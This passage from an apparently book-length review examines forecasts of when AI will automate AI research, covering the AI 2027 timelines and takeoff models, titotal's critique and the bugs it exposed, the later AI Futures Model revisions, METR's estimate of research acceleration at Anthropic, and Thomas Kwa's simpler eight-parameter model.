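| Input | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Time to the first doubling | 4.5 months | Judged, from measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
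| Horizon of a superhuman coder | Lifland: 10 working years; Jurkovic: 1.5 working months | Judged |
| Chance that doublings get faster even without AI's help | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% | Judged |
| How much faster, if so | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Judged |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months | Judged, from price trends |
| Speed-up of software progress from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5; Jurkovic: 5.5 | Judged |

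Only the first input is a direct measurement. Lifland's threshold of ten working years has an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years. The interval is this wide because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were not the best experts. The model also assumes that AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

Lifland puts more trust in the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. The forecasters first estimate when an AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. That is roughly what the best person would average in eight hours, and the top AI score at the time was about 0.6. They then list what such an AI would still lack and guess how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap.

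| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The estimate of the gap for longer tasks comes from the horizon trend, and the estimate of the cost gap draws on price data. The other estimates have much weaker support. For work without clear instructions, Lifland guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right.

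Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch did the same exercise. Their median for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch used the same range of dates as Lifland for RE-Bench and expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than he did, so its later date comes mostly from the gaps with the least data. With factors outside the models included, FutureSearch's overall median was 2033, Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, all later than 2027, the year in the story.

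### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder in March 2027, hold training compute fixed, and define three further milestones. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at the whole job, with the same advantages in speed and numbers as the coder. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at a leading company, measured in doublings of ability. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in every cognitive field.

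For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work. If a step would take people T years and the speed-up rises exponentially from m₀ to m₁ along the way, then

calendar time = (T / m₀) × (1 − m₀/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
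| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The steps compress 118 years of human research into about ten months. The full simulation also samples the uncertainty in the human-only times and gives a median of about a year. Its 80 percent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

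The speed-ups come from small surveys and guesses. The initial factor of 5 is the product of guessed gains from things like wasting less compute on faulty experiments. Lifland's median for the same quantity in the timelines model was 8.5. For the superhuman researcher, the same kind of multiplication gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They settled on 25 after two other calculations gave 26 and 24. The calculation that gave 24 started from a five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden also used. The survey implies a tenfold speed-up of software progress, which Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as the best researcher. Davidson and Houlden assumed copies of ordinary researchers and chose 8, so the factor of 2.5 accounts for much of the difference.

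The figure of 2.5 and the later jump to 250 both draw on the survey Davidson cites, which found a roughly sixfold gain from replacing median researchers with the best. The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters and were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Better judgment about experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25 in that gain. Two more jumps of 3.25 multiply the speed-up by roughly ten.

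The human-only time of 19 years comes from an assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose companies have accumulated ten years of research when AI matches their median researcher, and people would need five more years to reach the superhuman researcher. Total research then grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so research has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes about 19 more years. If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

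The same figures imply returns to research, r, of about 4, far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most estimates count only the reduction in compute needed to match an old AI. Some new abilities might be out of reach for old methods with any amount of compute, and they think Davidson's doubling of r to allow for better AI is too small. This is a reasonable objection to measuring efficiency alone, but it doesn't give a value for r, and the estimate of 4 depends on the guessed five years. FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff, with about a year between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher instead of 0.3 years.

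### Infinity after 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the timelines model and its code. The critique's main target was the superexponential case, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

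The total stays below 10 × T₀ for any n. With T₀ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029, even without AI speeding up research. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's ten working years.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
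| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

On the forecast's superexponential curve, a starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. A Reddit user had already run the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because over half of the simulated runs use other curves.

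The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written around December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how able the AI already is. By this rule, an AI with a one-second horizon would need almost 13 months for its first doubling, and one with a 15-nanosecond horizon about 16 years. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, similarly thought that the acceleration should begin only once the horizon reaches at least minutes.

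This is an adequate reply to the nanosecond example, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on only two numbers, T₀ and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. With the same T₀, the horizon becomes infinite after 7.5 years if that percentage is 5, and after 2.5 years if it is 15. The original model used 10 percent in every run, with no justification for that value. Lifland later added a range.

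The curve also implies very fast progress before the horizon becomes infinite. Once the horizon reaches ten working years, the next doubling takes about 25 days, even without counting any help from AI. Ord's point about generation times applies here too.

### Why the curve should bend

titotal found four arguments for faster doublings in the supplement and thought them all weak.

Lifland and Jurkovic had noted, as evidence of acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against acceleration, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

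They had also pointed out that the horizon doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months over the longer period. METR had warned that the speedup might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. It could also be a switch to a faster but steady exponential.

Another argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and examples of year-long projects are scarce.

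The last argument was that an AI better than people at everything would complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. The supplement mentioned this in a footnote but did not fully endorse it.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project concedes that the supplement argued the case poorly, but says the superexponential curve should have been given a probability above 45 percent. Its main argument is now that if an AI can reach an infinite time horizon with finite compute, the trend must at some stage rise faster than any exponential. The project also argues that long projects all need similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires them should improve at many long tasks at once.

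The argument from infinity shows that the curve has to bend eventually, but not that the bend has started or how sharp it is. Lifland tested the 10 percent figure by estimating, from his own coding experience, how hard successive doublings would be, without first checking what his estimates implied. They implied that between hours and weeks, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and between weeks and years, about 30 percent less. Even by his own estimates, a constant 10 percent is too high at first and too low later.

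### Speed-ups run backwards

The model's other source of acceleration is AI's help with research. It applies to every run, so even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially, which the supplement did not make clear. The code calculated the speed of software progress as

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

where x is the share of the distance to a superhuman coder that AI has covered. titotal ran this backwards to 2022 and got a speed-up below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down. The model thus implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

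The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to raise only the part of the speed-up above 1:

1 + 0.1 × 75^x

Halfway to the superhuman coder, this gives 1.87 instead of 3.06. The correction delayed the median by about nine months and made the superexponential curve match METR's older data better. The AI Futures Project admits that the better fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

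The episode is a good argument for testing forecasting models against past years. No one can yet observe the speed-up from a superhuman coder, but the same formula gave an estimate for 2022 that was plainly wrong.

### The write-up and the code

titotal also found that the RE-Bench extrapolation never entered the simulation. The supplement fits an S-curve to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, and finds that AI will reach 1.5 in 2026. The code instead uses date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal's own fit, with the ceiling left free, implied that scores had already nearly peaked. This is implausible, since many people score higher, but it shows that the data didn't determine the ceiling.

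The forecasters replied that the S-curve informed their ranges, and that the supplement listed those ranges and the reasons for departing from the fit. But they agreed that the explanation was unclear, and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose and their next model should drop it.

A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend had a similar problem. Its caption described doublings that got 15 percent easier each time, but the model used 10 percent, and the curve did not come from any run of the model. The AI Futures Project later found that the curve did not follow the 15 percent rule either. Readers who compared new AI systems with the graph were therefore not testing the model's forecast. Because the curve ran above the model's typical path in 2025, the comparison made the evidence for early dates look weaker than a comparison with the model would have.

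### Six curves through eleven points

METR's series then had 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three free parameters, and both fit almost equally well. For 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique ends with six curves, each with a plausible argument about which data to trust. The table gives the dates on which each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

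| Assumption about the trend | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
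| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data allow all of these lines.

### Is a flawed forecast worth publishing?

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had led Lifland to revise the model in May. The largest revision took better account of diminishing returns to research. These revisions and the later bug fix moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

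The forecasters maintained that 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's first reply, which thezvi quotes, called the model the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. The later response adds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and ignoring it means assuming that little will change.

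titotal has no objection to rough models as an exercise, but objects to people basing life decisions on them, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. thezvi replies that this holds forecasting to the standards of physics, where far more data exist, and that people can't put off their decisions until such data arrive. He accepted several of the objections, including the missing uncertainty, but thought they changed the date more than the basic picture. He would have preferred a simpler model with wider ranges.

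Both sides can be right because they are judging different uses of the model. A poor model can improve on an unexamined hunch if its users treat the output as a rough range. But the forecasters did not add a prominent warning about how much the supplement relied on intuition until December 2025. The AI Futures Project's successor, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have moved at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

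### Faults of the model and limits of the data

The coding bug, the unused RE-Bench fit, the misleading graph and the fixed 10 percent were faults of this particular model that the forecasters could fix. In April 2025, the superhuman coder was 28 months away in the time-horizon model, and the corrections increased this to 55 months. The bug and the neglect of diminishing returns both made the forecast too early. Such errors are hard to notice when most inputs are judgments, because an early date looks plausible to forecasters who already expect one. Lifland's overall estimate in April was 2030, close to his corrected model's forecast, so his judgment outside the model had been better than the original model's forecast.

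Like every power law whose exponent stays above 1, the superexponential curve reaches infinity at a date determined by a couple of parameters. This weakness matters more the further the forecaster extrapolates. Before any research speed-ups, the curve shortens the time to Jurkovic's threshold from 45 months to 29, and the time to Lifland's much higher threshold from 73 months to 37.

titotal's six curves are a problem for any forecast from this series, including METR's plain exponential. A simpler model has fewer parameters to misjudge, but it still assumes a shape for the trend, and METR's data can't show what horizon a superhuman coder needs. FutureSearch's exercise gives a rough idea of how much such judgments matter. Its forecasters used the same benchmarks-and-gaps structure as Lifland and Jurkovic, and their median was four or five years later.

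## The AI Futures Model and METR's smaller rival (2025–2026)

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its two AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model. The old timelines model stopped at the superhuman coder, and the old takeoff model started there and held training compute fixed. The new model uses one set of equations for the whole path, from AI that helps programmers to AI far beyond the best researchers, and lets compute keep growing. It has 33 parameters, and its developers say that data support only some of them. The rest, they say, are intuitive guesses, which visitors to the model's website can replace with their own.

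The developers divide the path into three stages because different parts of the equations drive progress at different times. AI first takes over coding, then takes over the judgment that guides research, and finally improves itself without human researchers.

### From the time horizon to an Automated Coder

The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, this AI, working alone on 5 percent of the company's compute, is as productive as the whole coding staff would be without AI. This bar is somewhat lower than the one for the superhuman coder in AI 2027.

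The AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizon to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. METR had extrapolated the horizon over calendar time, which works only if compute, staff and AI's own help keep growing as before. The model instead relates the horizon to effective compute. The forecasters choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need at 80 percent reliability and extend the past relationship to find how much effective compute that would take. The simulation then calculates when the leading company will have that much.

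Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, or three times for each tenfold increase in compute. If the best AI has a horizon of one hour and an Automated Coder needs one working year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to double about 11 times. That requires about 3.7 tenfold increases in compute, which take 3.7 years at the present pace. It takes less time if AI speeds up research and more if growth in the supply of chips slows.

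Two inputs to this calculation are judgments. One is the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote that he could not tell whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The other is whether each doubling gets easier or harder than the last, which the model represents with a "doubling difficulty growth factor". The table shows the example with three values of this factor.

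| Effective compute for each doubling, relative to the last | Factors of ten needed for 11 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% fewer factors of ten | 2.3 |
| The same | 3.7 |
| 10% more factors of ten | 6.2 |

The developers assume that doublings get easier because the horizon must eventually become infinite, as they argued in their reply to titotal. When Kokotajlo assumed a plain exponential and left his other settings alone, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential gave 2030.

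On the way to the Automated Coder, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in effective compute. The curve levels off at 105 percent so that AI can do all coding tasks at a finite level of effective compute. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about a third. The median σ between coding labour and experimental compute is 0.87, near the lower end of the range that Davidson considered most likely. Automated coding therefore speeds up research only until experiments become the bottleneck.

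### Research taste and the feedback after it

In the model, research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better coding lets a company set up experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more useful. Taste matters most when chips limit how many experiments the company can run. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers unnecessary.

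The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how much automated coding speeds up research, and how fast taste improves. Because there is no long record of AI's research taste, the developers estimated how fast it improves from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures.

In the third stage, the question is whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, with no improvement in coding and no new chips. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. It plays the same part as r > 1 in the standard equation, and depends on three quantities:

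- how much more the best researcher gets from an experiment than the median researcher does;
- how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows;
- how fast new ideas become harder to find.

With median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last, so taste alone isn't enough to make successive doublings faster. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took only about 70 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 22 months with the new median and 8 with the old one. But successive doublings do get faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the AI 2027 model.

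A takeoff can still be quick without a taste-only singularity, because compute keeps growing and coding automation adds a little. Some simulated takeoffs take only a few months, while others fizzle out and resume only when more chips are available. With the settings of Eli Lifland, another forecaster, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and 43 percent within three. He used his own judgment to raise these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips.

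The three quantities that decide the third stage concern the quality of researchers, whereas Davidson and Houlden converted every gain into extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers taste the more natural unit. Modelling taste comes closer to the intelligence explosion that Good described, but modellers have much less data on taste than on the compute needed to reach a given score.

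### Five years later than before

With Lifland's median settings, the AI 2027 model had forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027. The new model forecast it for December 2031. (The old model's exponential version gave September 2028, which makes the delay a little over three years.) The developers broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
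| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item has several causes. The old model in effect assumed that software never gets harder to improve, so permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate. It also overestimated the effect of partly automated coding, and about half of that overestimate came from the bug that titotal's critique brought to light.

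AI's measured horizons at 80 percent reliability had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, but this accounts for only 0.6 years of the five-year change in the forecast. Most of the rest came from changes to the equations and to the forecasters' judgments. The corrections were sensible, but they show that a model of this kind can be wrong by years because of its structure, regardless of the ranges on its parameters.

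### The revisions of April and August 2026

The forecasters' own median dates for an Automated Coder then moved earlier twice in eight months. They set these dates by adjusting the model's output using their judgment. In December 2025, the model gave late 2030 with Lifland's settings, and he changed this to 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
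|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from new data. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In response, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement determines that requirement.

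The one-hour example shows roughly how much each change contributed. Three working years are 12.6 doublings away, which take 69 months at 5.5 months each. The faster doubling time alone cuts this to 50 months, and the lower requirement alone cuts it to 60. Kokotajlo's revision was therefore mostly a response to data, provided that the recent pace lasts. In December he had thought it probably wouldn't, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning faster than they could sustain.

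By August the forecasters wanted to depend less on the horizon. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists "huge weaknesses" in the method, including doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The horizon was also becoming harder to track, since long tasks are expensive to build and to time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

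The forecasters' preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They model uplift minus one, the speed that AI adds, as growing exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

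| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | The low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | autumn 2027 |

An advantage of uplift is that the forecast depends little on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the Automated Coder by less than four months. The inputs are weaker than the method, though. The evidence for a short doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later. The lower figure is the median answer of a group chosen for its heavy use of Claude Code, while the higher one is an average from a separate survey. Kokotajlo partly allowed for this by using a doubling time of five months, when the surveys implied about 3.5.

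In the full model, the present uplift and its growth rate determine how automation rises with effective compute. The level needed for an Automated Coder follows from that, so nobody has to choose it directly. A third anchor uses revenue. The AI Futures Project observed that the leading AI company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed what revenue a company would have when it reached an Automated Coder.

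All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would produce. Their agreement is a weaker check than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the same model turned each anchor into a date. The developers also concede that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views.

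In August, the model also began to simulate the training run that turns better software into a better AI, which slowed the simulated takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also settled that month that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They had not been clear or consistent about this before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

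In November the forecasters made a larger change in response to a single estimate. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

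The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice its historical pace, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

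The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts handle the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

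METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't check the attribution, which is the most important step for a model of feedback.

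If 80 percent of the extra speed comes from AI, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. With the figure that includes other developers, the multiplier would be 1.3.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR but did not take part in this project, explained why a factor near 2 is larger than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from overall progress to the researchers:

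1. Progress in effective compute comes from both software and training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of it, software alone must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software gain. Cotra allows for a software gain of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9.
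3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so holding the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about 12 times, which roughly agrees with Cotra's figure. This is encouraging, but staff reports have been too high before, and Cotra's figure changes a good deal with the assumption in the second step. Cotra describes the tenfold gain as every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than having ten times as many people.

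### A superhuman researcher in 2027

This had been unlikely under the forecasters' model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's median in August had been just before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

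They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
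| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row shows a weakness of the update. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameters unchanged and discarded every simulation that disagreed with METR's estimate. The few that remained had unusually fast settings, which also kept later progress fast. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled that of a median human researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

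Filtering is reasonable if the model is right and only its settings were uncertain, but an observation this unlikely under the model also suggests that the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusions. The simple extrapolations in the table also point to 2027 or 2028 without relying on the model's feedback equations, which makes the new date more credible than the filtered result alone would. However, they too depend on Anthropic's data.

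The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

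### Eight parameters

In February 2026, METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa. The model, which Kwa spent about 15 hours on, keeps the basic ideas of the AI Futures Model but cuts its 33 parameters to eight. It drops research taste, the time horizon and any stage at which AI does all of the work.

With A for algorithmic efficiency, the equations are

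dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (C·A/E)^v

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The first line is the standard equation with two inputs. As in Davidson's 2023 model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, which multiplies the human labour on each by 1/(1−f), or by 100 at 99 percent automation. AI does its own tasks so fast that they never limit the pace of research.

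The second line is an S-curve that approaches full automation but never reaches it. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises as effective compute C·A grows beyond E.

| Input | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25 to 50% |
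| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5 to 67 times |
| Labour's share of research input, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to labour and compute together, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

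Kwa calls these values educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. A hand calculation with values from the middle of the ranges comes close to the model's forecast. AI starts at 37.5 percent of tasks, so f/(1−f) is 0.6. At 99 percent of tasks the ratio is 99, or 165 times as high. The middle value of v is 1/2.85, so effective compute has to rise by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. Software and chips together multiply effective compute by 13 a year at the start, and at that rate a two-million-fold rise takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. The full simulation gives a later median, in 2032, because software gets harder to improve and the growth of compute slows.

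In the model, 99 percent automation by itself can raise research output only modestly. The middle value of α is about 0.21, so a hundredfold gain in human labour per task multiplies research output by only 100^0.21, or 2.6. Most of the 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output simulated by 2035 comes from growing compute. Software efficiency still improves between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold in most runs, without a taste-only singularity or an ever faster time horizon.

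The date depends mostly on two inputs, β and the speed of automation. If β is 0.9, so that improvement gets harder quickly, the median moves to 2034. Slower automation moves it to 2036 only if effective compute has to grow by more than a factor of 37 for AI to go from automating half of the tasks to automating 73 percent. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or is deliberately slowed.

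### Detail against simplicity

Kwa mainly objects to the larger model's doubling difficulty growth factor. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this factor, and that direct measures such as uplift would give much narrower ranges. More generally, he warns that complex models can be sensitive to their assumptions, fit past data too closely and be hard to understand.

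The August revision went in the direction he had recommended, since the forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight. This helped with the most fragile input, but the larger model still needs many others. A reader who disputes Kwa's date has two numbers to check, while one who disputes a date from the AI Futures Model may have to check dozens, some of which the forecasters deliberately made to vary together.

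One argument for a more detailed model is that Kwa considers his own suitable for predicting when AI automates research but not for the takeoff that follows. Takeoff, in his view, depends on research taste that exceeds any human's, which a model with a single kind of research labour can't represent. Some of his simplifications are also deliberately conservative. He assumed that no task can substitute for another and that AI never automates the last small share of work, whereas the larger model allows weak substitution and full automation. He made a less conservative choice in letting labour and compute substitute a little more easily (σ = 1), but found that this hardly changed his results.

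Having fewer parameters also doesn't protect a model from a wrong premise that several modellers share. In Kwa's equations, the uplift to human labour is 1/(1−f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI does, so Cotra's tenfold gain means that AI does at least 90 percent of them. With middle settings and the starting growth rates, the model reaches that point at the beginning of 2029. If METR's autumn estimate and Cotra's reading of it are right, AI had reached it by late 2026, and the small model's date was also too late. Kwa thinks that testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible either, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

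Kwa's model is better for seeing why modellers' beliefs at the start of 2026 implied a date around the early 2030s, but it lacks the details needed to judge whether a particular policy would slow a takeoff.

### Pricing a six-week delay

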